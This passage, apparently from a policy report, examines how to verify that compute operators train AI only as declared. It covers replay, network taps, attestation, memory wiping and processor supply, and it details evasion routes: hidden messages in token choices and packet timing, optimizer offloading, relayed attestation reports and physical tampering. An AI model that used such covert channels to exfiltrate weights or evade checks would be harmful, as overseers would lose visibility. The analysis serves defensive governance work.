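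Replaying the work takes little computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Rerunning them takes about 3.8×10^18 operations, slightly more than two steps of the reference run.

The verifier should sample answers for replay and check every large incoming file separately, because sampling requests and file transfers together could easily miss a transfer of secret weights. Cankaya's study of network taps assumes that 100,000 GPUs handle 10,000 requests per second, which is about seven per second for a 72-chip pod. If the pod secretly received new weights every 1,500 seconds, there would be one transfer for every 10,800 requests, and a verifier making 3,200 challenges would have only a 26% chance of picking a transfer. But the pod would use the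 secret weights for all its answers, so almost any challenged answer should fail the replay.

### Where the taps sit

Taps can only record traffic that passes them. The cost estimates below come from Cankaya's study and exclude physical security.

| Location of taps | What they capture | What they miss | Share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data center | Requests, answers and files going in or out | All exchanges inside | Less than 0.01% |
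| Storage network | Models and datasets loaded, checkpoints saved | Exchanges between chips | 0.3–0.75% |
| Network between accelerators | Samples of gradients and activations | Exchanges inside a server or a copper-wired rack | 0.2–1.5% |

The data center's edge is the easiest place to start recording traffic. A group of 256 H100s generating text at full capacity sends out less than 1 gigabit per second, including formatting. If the ungoverned processors are in another building, all the gradients, activations and new weights have to cross the edge. If they are elsewhere in the same data center, edge taps record only the final results.

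Internal links carry far more traffic, with the same 256 GPUs able to exchange about 205 terabits per second with other groups, which is too much to store. Cankaya suggests putting a passive splitter on every link and recording a random 0.01% of the traffic. Each sample would be labeled with its job, layer and training step so that the verifier could rerun the matching part of the declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

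Copper links limit this approach because passive splitters work only on optical fiber. Tapping copper would require new hardware and help from manufacturers. In current Nvidia racks, 72 GPUs exchange data over copper. Google's pods can contain over 9,000 accelerators, so an entire frontier training run could happen within one pod, and taps between pods would miss its traffic.

None of these taps can record traffic between a chip and its own host. If the hosts computed the weight updates, taps between servers could still sample the gradients that the chips average with one another, and storage taps could record saved checkpoints. The trained model would also have to leave the data center or produce answers there, and the operator would have to explain the resulting traffic. But the verifier would need weight snapshots or access to the host to check the update itself.

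### Encrypted links

A tap can hash encrypted traffic, but the verifier needs the keys later, when it challenges a hash. Traffic from the internet is often decrypted before it reaches the chips, so a tap beyond that point records readable data. On links that are still encrypted, the operator usually has the keys and can save them for a challenge.

Confidential computing is an exception because the hardware hides the keys even from the operator. If it discards them after use, nobody can decrypt the recorded traffic. Nvidia is moving toward encrypting traffic between its chips this way, although Cankaya reported in April 2026 that most frontier computing still used unencrypted internal links. A scheme could require tapped links to stay unencrypted, but customers would then lose some protection against the operator. An attested boundary that depends on confidential computing could therefore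 make network taps less useful.

### When replay gives slightly different numbers

Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the software or the number of requests in a batch. An honest operator's work might therefore fail an exact comparison.

Cankaya's experiments suggest that this problem is largely solvable for inference. Repeated runs gave identical bits when the chip model, the weights, the division of work among chips, the software and the batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were a few programs that let parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. The operator can record all five conditions, and usually only the batch size changes while a service is running.

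Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and imitates how several Nvidia GPUs round numbers. It reproduced the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model exactly, so a verifier might not need the same chips as the operator. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that statistical comparisons will still be necessary when providers use different software and chips.

Training is harder to replay. Cankaya did not test the backward pass or the averaging of gradients. Some widely used software for the backward pass adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although DeepSeek uses versions with a fixed order. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that small differences also accumulate over a run and lead to different final weights.

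Verifiers can replay short segments to limit this accumulation. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) records hashes of the intermediate results between blocks of layers. The verifier can then rerun the forward pass, backward pass and weight update for a few layers and steps it chooses. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimized training systems, so it compares gradients and allows for small differences between machines. According to the paper, checks that compare only the weights at the end of a segment are easier to fool, especially when the segment is long.

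An operator who disguises offloaded training as inference would therefore face the more precise test. An operator who declares a training run but secretly adds gradients from other processors would face a test that tolerates small differences, but a contribution large enough to speed up training would probably change the gradients much more than rounding does.

### Hidden messages in permitted traffic

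An operator could also hide data in traffic that the rules allow. If replay has to tolerate small numerical differences, the operator can choose among several acceptable tokens and encode a message in the choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way. With 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

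At the same rate, the reference run's 1,024 chips could send about 26 kB/s. One set of full gradients would take 63 days to send, which rules out offloading the optimizer step this way. The gradients for a rank-1 adapter are 26 MB and would take 17 minutes. Exact replay would close this channel by allowing only one correct answer.

Other channels are smaller or easier to limit. The operator could vary the timing and order of packets, so the gateway would send them on a fixed schedule and in a fixed order. The operator could also fake hardware failures at chosen moments, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about 1 kilobit per day. Radio signals from computer memory have carried about 1,000 bits per second over 3 meters in laboratory tests, so the building also needs shielding or jamming.

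The gateway does not limit data hidden in incoming prompts, images or files. Bandwidth caps would slow such transfers, but only a check on the weights in memory or on later outputs would reveal that the chip was using the hidden data.

### Protecting the operator's secrets

Operators won't accept replay if it exposes their models or their customers' data. Scher and Thiergart note that both sides would have to trust the data center that reruns the work, which could require new hardware or very strict security. Cankaya's system overview proposes keeping the data inside the operator's facility and releasing a verdict only when the three computers agree. The verifier's computer could still leak one bit at a time by deliberately causing disagreements, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults.

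Hashes can also reveal short messages. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that someone with one specialized chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend covering at least ten tokens per hash, or hashing larger groups of packets.

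### What people have built

Inference replay is the most advanced part, since Cankaya has demonstrated it on real GPUs with standard software. Researchers have also built prototypes that replay parts of training.

Companies already sell taps that record and timestamp traffic at high speed. The Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 of them to monitor trading. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing, but their design assumes everyone trusts the switch.

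Cankaya and colleagues' gateway combines these functions for two parties that distrust each other. So far it exists as a design and a slow software simulation. The researchers expect that a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months. The isolated room for checking challenges is only a design. Its closest precedents are systems that analyzed radiation from nuclear warheads and gave inspectors only a pass or fail result.

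## Extending verification to host CPUs and system memory

If the hosts run the optimizer step, the gradients and new weights never pass a network tap, and the governed chips' attestation reports don't cover the processor that receives the gradients. The verifier then needs evidence from the host to check the update directly. Most server CPUs already have security features that could provide this evidence, and Nvidia designed its 2026 racks to attest CPUs and GPUs together. These features are good at showing what software a declared processor runs, but much worse at showing that no undeclared processor is doing part of the computation.

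### How a host and its GPUs produce one report

Chip companies built these features so that customers could run confidential work on rented servers without trusting the cloud provider. The process begins with measured boot, in which a small piece of trusted code hashes the next program before running it when the server starts, that program hashes the one after it, and so on. The server stores the hashes in a protected chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can later sign them. The chain can continue from the firmware into the operating system and applications, as Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*.

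Work then runs inside a protected virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and normally the software that manages it can read its memory. In a protected virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the memory with keys the managing software never has. The CPU also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Intel's version is called TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA.

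Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU, and the virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report before using the GPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the chip derives its signing key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The checking software compares every measurement in the report with a list of approved values. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

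The CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange over PCIe. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after attestation succeeds.

Finally, the server combines the CPU and GPU evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) presents a system in which the virtual machine puts the GPU report into a free field of the CPU's report, so the CPU's signature covers both. *C8s* (2026) also adds the GPU evidence to one report per server. Intel documents a service that checks combined reports for H100 and B200 GPUs.

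With such a report, a verifier could confirm that the host runs an approved training program that updates the weights by a declared rule and logs hashes of the gradients, optimizer state and new weights. This would restore the record of updates that is missing when a scheme attests only the accelerators. The measurement covers only software loaded at launch, so the approved program must also block any other code from running later.

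### Three claims about a server

A verifier who is worried about offloading would like to establish three claims:

1. This processor runs this software.
2. This accelerator is bound to this host.
3. No other processor is attached.

Attestation is good evidence for the claim about software, provided that the verifier trusts the manufacturer and the signing keys stay secret, since anyone who extracts a key can forge reports.

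Binding an accelerator to its host is harder, because genuine reports can come from different machines. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) describe attacks that combine such reports. A dishonest operator could present a GPU's report with one from a compliant CPU elsewhere, while the GPU's real host did something different. The paper's remedy ties the virtual machine's report to evidence from the TPM of the physical server. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* adds a weaker protection by requiring all later reports to come from the same network address. That would do little against an operator who runs the network.

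The claim that no other processor is attached is even harder to verify, because a report covers only the devices that take part. NVIDIA's *Releases*, the notes for its remote attestation service, describe one signed result per device and an overall result for the evidence submitted. If a server submits valid evidence for eight GPUs, the overall result is the same whether or not the server contains a ninth. Many graphics cards can't produce a report at all. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation requires data center parts and doesn't reveal where a machine is.

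NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires all GPUs on a host to be in confidential mode and to belong to one protected virtual machine. This helps a little, but a condition for technical support doesn't prove what the server contains, and it doesn't apply to other companies' accelerators or to a computer connected over a network.

Taken literally, the third claim is also false for nearly every AI server, because network cards and management controllers have their own processors. In one of the switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack, NVIDIA lists five components that attest separately, including a CPU's firmware and a programmable chip. The verifier therefore needs a list of permitted processors.

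It may be easier to control where the data goes. A device outside the protected virtual machine receives only what the software inside sends to it. If the verifier has approved that software, and the software sends gradients and activations only to declared devices, an undeclared card in the same server gets nothing useful.

This works only while the governed chips run inside the approved virtual machine. Confidential mode is optional on current GPUs, so an operator could produce a clean report and then restart the server with the mode off. The verifier would have to request reports at unpredictable times and treat any gap as unaccounted use. In the reference run, a one-hour gap is long enough for almost 900 training steps.

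### Rack-scale systems at the end of 2026

Support for multiple GPUs is further along than Ansari's April assessment suggested. Nvidia supports protected virtual machines with multiple B200s. For the H100 and H200, it offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which it describes as covering eight GPUs and four switches in one virtual machine. That mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Attestation measures the switches as well as the GPUs.

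The Vera Rubin NVL72 is NVIDIA's first attempt to protect a whole rack. It contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA (2026) wrote in May that hardware attestation would ensure the system is "tamper-proof", and expected production shipments to begin in the fall.

Nvidia's own engineers were more cautious a month later. In a conference talk on the company's attestation plans, Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. Their list of problems for the whole industry included binding separate components together so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a part. They also mentioned inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

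The software looks unfinished too. Nvidia's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* lists extra Linux kernel patches for protected virtual machines on Vera. Containers are a common way of packaging cloud software, and Nvidia supports confidential containers on platforms that pair its GPUs with Intel or AMD CPUs, but not on Vera or its predecessor, Grace. A scheme that started today would probably have to rely on servers with Intel or AMD CPUs.

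### Where a governed chip ends

Like the GH200, the Vera Rubin combines a CPU and a GPU in one package. A rule that covers "AI chips" has to specify whether the CPU in such a package counts as part of the chip.

If only the GPU is governed, the optimizer step can move to the CPU in the same package. According to NVIDIA, the link to a Vera CPU carries 1.8 TB/s across both directions, so the 137 MB of gradients that each chip sends per step in the reference run could cross in about 0.15 milliseconds. The CPU can have up to 1.5 TB of memory, more than the 840 GB of optimizer state for the entire run.

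If verification covers the whole package, moving the update to the CPU no longer offloads it to an ungoverned processor. The verifier then counts the CPU's memory and arithmetic, and attestation has to cover the CPU's software. This is plausible on Vera because it has Arm's CCA. Tom's Hardware reports that Vera also has the extensions that assign devices to a protected virtual machine, including devices that share memory directly with the CPU.

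Nvidia's Grace CPU is a problem for this definition because the verifier would classify it as governed without being able to attest a protected virtual machine on it. Nvidia fixed the design before Arm had fully ratified the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) standard, according to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* on Nvidia's developer forum. Operators will probably keep using Grace-based GH200 and GB200 systems for years.

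Nvidia also sells Vera CPUs without GPUs, in racks of 256, so the same processor would be governed in one rack and ungoverned in another. A full CPU rack has up to about 400 TB of memory, enough to hold the optimizer state of a 33-trillion-parameter model. At its peak memory bandwidth of 300 TB/s, the rack could perform the reference run's update in under 10 milliseconds.

A definition based on data flow would avoid some of these problems. It could cover any processor that receives weights, gradients or activations from a governed chip, whatever the product is called. But the definition would then depend on transfers the verifier is trying to detect, so it would work better for setting what must be declared than for finding violations.

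### When the operator owns the machine

*TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the memory protection on recent hardware. Rezabek and colleagues note that manufacturers explicitly exclude active tampering from the attacks these protections are meant to stop. Commercial users can often accept this because they expect the cloud provider to guard the building, but in verification the party guarding the building is the one under suspicion.

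A valid report is therefore strong evidence only if the operator can't tamper with the server unnoticed. Seals, surprise visits and the risk of a whistleblower may provide enough assurance for a national regulator checking a company. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes extending attestation to a whole data center and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls. Much of the technology exists, but Aarne argues that governments can't mandate it or negotiate over it without precise standards.

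A deeper problem for rival states is that bringing the host inside the attested boundary adds the CPU's maker to the companies both sides have to trust. Cankaya considers it unlikely that either side would trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, or even their own. Inspecting the chips doesn't solve this. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

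Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about security features in the chips, which they think could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. They also warn that states may have to replace insecure chips.

### Filling memory and timing the answers

Other checks rely less on the operator's chips being secure. Cankaya aims for a complete verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

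| Check | Maturity | Downtime | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory challenges and wiping | Early experiments | Tens of minutes for a pod's memory, hours for its solid-state drives | Low with one probe per group of linked chips, high with one per server |
| Power and resource accounting | Meters exist, but methods to interpret them need research | None | Possibly millions of sensors, no published total |
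| Physical inspection | Possible now, but tamper-proof enclosures need development | Only for the servers under inspection | Inspectors, guards and cameras, no published total |

In a memory challenge, the verifier fills a server's free memory with random data, requests unpredictable pieces and times the answers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* used the same method in its 60 GB test of GPU memory. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes 1 to 2 microseconds, and reading from even a very fast solid-state drive takes about 3 microseconds. Cankaya estimates that the delay from another server would be about ten times the timing noise on a well-tuned connection.

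The random data must be impossible to compress. If the server generates it from a short seed, recomputing a piece has to take noticeably longer than reading it, or the operator could keep only the seed and free the memory.

Once the memory is full, a gap is easy to find. In the reference run, each of the 128 hosts would hold 6.6 GB of optimizer state, or about 0.4% of the memory in a server with 1.5 TB. A random request would have a 0.4% chance of hitting the missing part, so about 680 requests would detect it with 95% probability.

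Filling the memory is the difficult part, because a working server needs room for its operating system, its programs and perhaps a large KV cache. Any of these could conceal 6.6 GB, so memory challenges on a busy host can't rule out an offloaded optimizer in a run of this size.

A full wipe avoids this problem by stopping all work and overwriting everything. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 30.5 TB of memory, including CPU memory, which would take about 41 minutes to fill over a 100-gigabit link. A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of the rack's time, and a daily one 2.8%. Wiping the solid-state drives as well would take several times as long.

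The verifier would have to simultaneously wipe all the machines that share fast links, or disconnect them from one another. Otherwise the operator could keep the hidden state on one machine while another is wiped.

After a wipe, the operator of a hidden training run has to reload its state from outside. At Lucid Computing's proposed cap, loading the reference model's optimizer state would take almost two hours. The delay wouldn't stop the run, but the data would have to pass through the network taps, and the operator would have to explain it.

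Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier systems put the probe beside the memory. The 60 GB test distinguished a GPU's memory from its host's, but the delay may be too small to detect when the GPU and host share a package with a fast internal link, in which case the verifier would have to fill both memories. Another open problem is that a wipe might not reach the spare capacity inside solid-state drives.

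### Accounting for power and working time

Resource accounting is compute accounting in which the verifier has confirmed the entries by replay. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if the confirmed work filled the cluster's time, the operator had no capacity for anything else. Replay can also reveal the batch size and how the chips divided the work. A simulation could use these to estimate how much memory, bandwidth and arithmetic the work needed, and the verifier could compare the estimate with the amount of text or gradients produced.

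On the host, an offloaded optimizer uses too little of everything for this to work well:

| Resource on one host | Use by the offloaded optimizer in the reference run |
|---|---|
| CPU time | 0.07 seconds of each 4.1-second step, or 1.7% |
| Memory | 6.6 GB, or 0.4% of 1.5 TB |
| Memory traffic | 15 GB per step, or 3.7 GB/s on average |
| Extra power | Less than 9 watts on average |

Loading data or answering more requests could easily change a host's activity by more than this.

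Hidden accelerators are easier to find because they need much more power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 2,048 hidden chips needed to keep all 1,024 governed chips busy with forward passes would draw up to 1.4 megawatts. Even a rough meter on the building's supply should detect that. The operator with 54 hidden chips would add at most 38 kilowatts, about 5% of what the declared chips draw. Since the energy per operation can vary twofold, a verifier might not be able to tell 38 kilowatts from normal variation.

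Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the errors make this approach best for detecting large violations. A way to predict how efficiently a given cluster can run a given workload, and how much power it should draw, would reduce the errors, but Baker and colleagues list this as missing.

A verifier could also use up idle processor time, much as a memory challenge uses up free memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes long chains of squarings in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a chain. Running many chains at once keeps a GPU busy, and a short proof lets the verifier check the answer without repeating the work. A similar task could occupy a host's CPU. But it would waste electricity and would have to leave enough capacity for honest work, and the optimizer might fit within that capacity because it needs less than 2% of the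 CPU's time.

### Inspecting the servers

Physical inspection is the most direct way to check whether an undeclared processor is attached. An inspector can open a server, compare its parts with the permitted list, and trace its cables.

Suppose the operator has hidden 54 undeclared accelerator cards in the reference run's 128 servers. If each card were in a different server, inspecting six servers at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If the operator packed all the cards into seven servers, inspectors would have to open 44 servers for a 95% chance. But a server with eight extra cards would draw about twice its declared power, so power meters on each rack would help where random inspection is weakest.

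Inspectors can verify a server's state only on the day they visit. Cankaya would therefore use continuous monitoring to record who enters the data center and which devices they handle, with occasional checks of randomly chosen equipment. Tamper-proof enclosures would make it harder to add a card between visits. To protect its secrets, the operator could require inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

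Ruiloba Portilla notes that inspectors can look for hidden rooms and equipment while a data center is being built, but can't easily do so in an existing one.

Inspectors also can't tell what a chip does by looking at it. A network card may have a powerful processor for legitimate reasons, and a counterfeit part may look like a permitted one. Cankaya would still distrust a chip from the other side after an inspection. Inspection can't reveal an optimizer running on the host's own CPU, because that CPU belongs in the server. To check for this, the verifier needs attestation of the host's software or a replay of the weight update.

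## Supply of ungoverned processors

Almost any server can run an offloaded optimizer step, but the backward passes of a very large run would need tens of thousands of fast chips. A verifier's chance of noticing that many chips depends partly on which processors the rules cover.

### What current rules and proposals cover

Most rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, the definitions section of a draft treaty on superhuman AI, gives the formula as

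TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,840.

Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a US license to send China a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, according to Walton. A second limit, on TPP per square millimeter, keeps buyers from matching that computing power with many weaker data center chips. The controls restrict who may buy a chip but don't require anyone to monitor its use. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless use the controls' criteria to define the AI chips that a verification scheme should track.

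The US changed its controls twice in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) began to consider some sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200. Until then, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could legally buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

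In November, BIS (2026) extended the controls to remote use of chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million TPP, equal to 758 H100s. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than that to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that share work as a unit count as one data center.

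The strictest threshold is in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes that the US and China lead a coalition that limits training and tracks AI chips. Countries would have to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The agreement would also ban all training above 10^24 operations, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V* calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit.

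| Rule or proposal | Date | Threshold | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, reporting of clusters | October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 |
| US export controls, single chips | Since November 17, 2023 | TPP of 4,800 | 0.3 |
| US case-by-case review of sales to China | Since January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | 1.3 |
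| US controls on remote access | Since November 19, 2026 | TPP of 12 million | 758 |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | November 2025, widened April 2026 | 15,840 TFLOP/s or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | 16 |
| Baker and colleagues' scope | 2025 | Thousands of high-end AI chips | Thousands |

MIRI added the memory limit after Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) showed that a limit on speed alone lets an unregistered cluster hold a large model. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have more than three times as much memory. But the limit counts only the high-bandwidth memory attached to accelerators (MIRI, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). A host with 1.5 TB of system memory exceeds 1,280 GB on its own, but none of that memory counts toward the limit, so adding the limit has no effect on optimizer offloading.

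### What they leave out

Host CPUs fall outside almost all of these definitions. The draft treaty covers chips designed mainly for AI and other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it. Under the draft, countries would also avoid keeping AI chips with other chips, except ancillary ones, which presumably include the CPUs in the same servers.

Gaming cards are close to the export limit. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports that the RTX 4090 exceeded the limit by about 10%, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* adds that building the slower card into a larger system would not bring it under the controls. The slower card's successor, the RTX 5090D, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,750. Nvidia rates the full RTX 5090 at 1.4 times the speed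 of the 5090D for AI, which implies a TPP of about 6,700.

The buyer's government can restrict supply too. Peddie's *Second best not good enough says China* reports that Chinese customs began refusing a later version of the card, the RTX 5090 D v2, in May 2026. Nvidia had cut the card's memory from 32 GB to 24 GB to satisfy US rules.

Older accelerators can be above the thresholds and still be missing from a verifier's records. The A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992, but Nvidia introduced it in 2020, so owners have had years to resell or move theirs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers chips that have already left the factory much harder to track than new ones, which come from a few plants. Many existing chips also lack the firmware they would need for remote location checks, Rahman notes, and that gap will last as long as the chips remain useful.

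Chips from another country's supply chain may also be ungoverned. According to Rahman, Huawei's Ascend 910C runs at 600 TFLOP/s, about 60% of an H100's speed, and has 128 GB of memory. An agreement between the US and China could cover this chip, but a scheme that relied on US export licenses would have little control over it, because a Chinese company designs it and sells it in China.

### Memory for the optimizer

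The optimizer state takes 12 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 12 TB, compared with 840 GB for the reference run. Storing the 16-bit gradients as well raises the total to 14 TB, which fits in ten servers with 1.5 TB each.

Speed sets a slightly higher requirement. If the model is dense, trains on 16 million tokens per step and reaches 10^26 operations in 100 days, each step lasts 8.3 seconds. In Maurya and colleagues' tests, one server's CPUs could update 8 billion parameters per second, so 16 servers could finish an update within a step.

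A cluster fast enough for this run would have about 28,900 chips like those in the reference run, in some 3,600 servers with eight chips each. The CPUs in those servers would together have over 200 times the capacity that the optimizer needs. Memory chips were scarce and expensive in 2026, but the shortage would hardly constrain an operator who already owned thousands of servers.

### Processors for the backward pass

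Reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days takes 1.16×10^19 operations per second, of which the backward passes account for 7.7×10^18. Reinforcement learning requires less computation from the ungoverned processors. If generation takes 4.5 times as much compute as training, as in INTELLECT-2, training accounts for 18% of the operations, or 2.1×10^18 per second.

The table assumes that every processor sustains 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, about the same fraction as the chips in the reference run. This is probably too high for CPUs and gaming cards, which have slower memory and slower connections to one another.

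| Processor | Peak speed | Needed for the backward passes | Needed for the reinforcement learning trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | 990 TFLOP/s | 19,000 | 5,300 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 600 TFLOP/s | 32,000 | 8,800 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 TFLOP/s | 62,000 | 17,000 |
| Server CPU with matrix units, 128 cores | 262 TFLOP/s | 74,000 | 20,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 210 TFLOP/s | 92,000 | 25,000 |
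| Nvidia Grace CPU | 3 TFLOP/s | 6.4 million | 1.8 million |

The RTX 5090's TPP corresponds to 419 TFLOP/s, but Nvidia's gaming cards run at half that speed when they add up results in 32-bit precision, the usual choice for training. The resulting 210 TFLOP/s is consistent with MIRI's statement that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

Intel's recent server CPUs have matrix units that perform 1,024 16-bit operations per core in each clock cycle, so 128 cores at 2 GHz reach 262 TFLOP/s. CPUs were several orders of magnitude slower than GPUs when Microsoft's researchers designed ZeRO-Offload, but with matrix units the gap can be as small as a factor of four. Such a CPU scores about 4,200 by the TPP formula, not far below the export limit for a single chip. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that specialized hardware might not remain the only hardware used for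 frontier AI work, and left open which chips should count as AI chips.

Even with these circuits, the governed chips' host CPUs would be far too slow for the backward pass. If each of the reference run's 128 servers had two of these CPUs, the 256 CPUs together would match 67 governed chips, but the work needs 2,048.

Moving only the weight gradients would halve the number of processors needed for the backward passes. The capacity bound implies that any of these fleets could complete the whole run in 150 days without governed chips.

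### How the numbers compare with world supply

Only the fleet built from Grace CPUs is obviously out of reach for a state. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the AI chips sold by then had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. A register covering 99.8% of that computing power would still omit the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, enough for the entire 10^26-operation run.

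Supply is tighter for a state that depends on its own chips. In June 2025, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The backward passes would take about a sixth of them. Chinese companies also need these chips for ordinary business, so diverting that many might attract attention.

Gaming cards are much more plentiful. Manufacturers sell more than 30 million graphics cards a year, although few are as fast as the RTX 5090.

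The cost would be a serious obstacle for most companies but not for a large state. Rahman prices an A100 at $7,000, an H100 at $25,000 and an Ascend 910C at $26,000, and estimates that servers and networking roughly double the cost. A fleet for the backward passes would then cost about $870 million with A100s, $970 million with H100s or $1.7 billion with 910Cs.

### What a large fleet would reveal

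A fleet of 16 ordinary servers for the optimizer step would fit in one or two racks and could have many other uses, so its presence would reveal almost nothing. A fleet for the backward pass would be much more visible.

**Power and space.** Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts. The 19,000 H100s in the table would need about 23 megawatts and fill about 2,400 eight-GPU servers. The RTX 5090s would draw 53 megawatts at their rated 575 watts each, before cooling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that only about 500 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, so a fleet kept in one place would be at one of relatively few sites that large. *Article V* suggests that intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but that it is unclear whether they can find sites with 1,000.

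Smaller sites are harder to detect by their power use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a load of six megawatts, about what 5,500 US homes use, would reveal a secret site. They also note that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a fleet with the same computing capacity will need less power over time. It is also hard to distinguish AI from scientific computing using power readings for a whole building. Ansari found no published false alarm rate for detecting training this way.

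Dividing the fleet among small sites makes offloading the backward pass much harder, because DiLoCo doesn't reduce the flow of activations. For a model as wide as the reference run's, the roughly 9,600 governed chips running forward passes would send out about 620 TB/s, enough to fill more than 49,000 network links of 100 gigabits per second. A fleet used only as a reinforcement learning trainer would avoid this problem, because it receives text instead of activations.

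Governments already collect useful purchasing records for chips under export control. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require license applicants to submit a purchase order and the total TPP of each item, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity ordered. *Article V* would also have countries use distributors' sales records and interview technicians who build data centers.

Records are weakest for the processors that verification schemes leave out. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records, and shops sell gaming cards to anyone. *Article V* calls for countries to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, a threshold that three RTX 5090s would exceed. It doesn't require buyers to register, because the drafters expect few loose chips to remain once countries have cataloged their clusters.

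Renting chips leaves records too, since cloud companies log chip-hours and networking for billing. But Ansari notes that those records stay with each provider, and a customer can split its work among several.

The people who work on a large fleet of ungoverned processors may be the best source of information about it. Rahman rates whistleblower programs highly effective against companies because a bigger operation needs more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and thus has more people who could report it. Rahman does not rate them highly effective against states.

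### The case for covering more processors

The main argument for lower and wider thresholds is that fixed ones go out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued, a verifier would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Faster hardware adds to the problem. Baker and colleagues note that future consumer products may perform as well as today's industrial chips.

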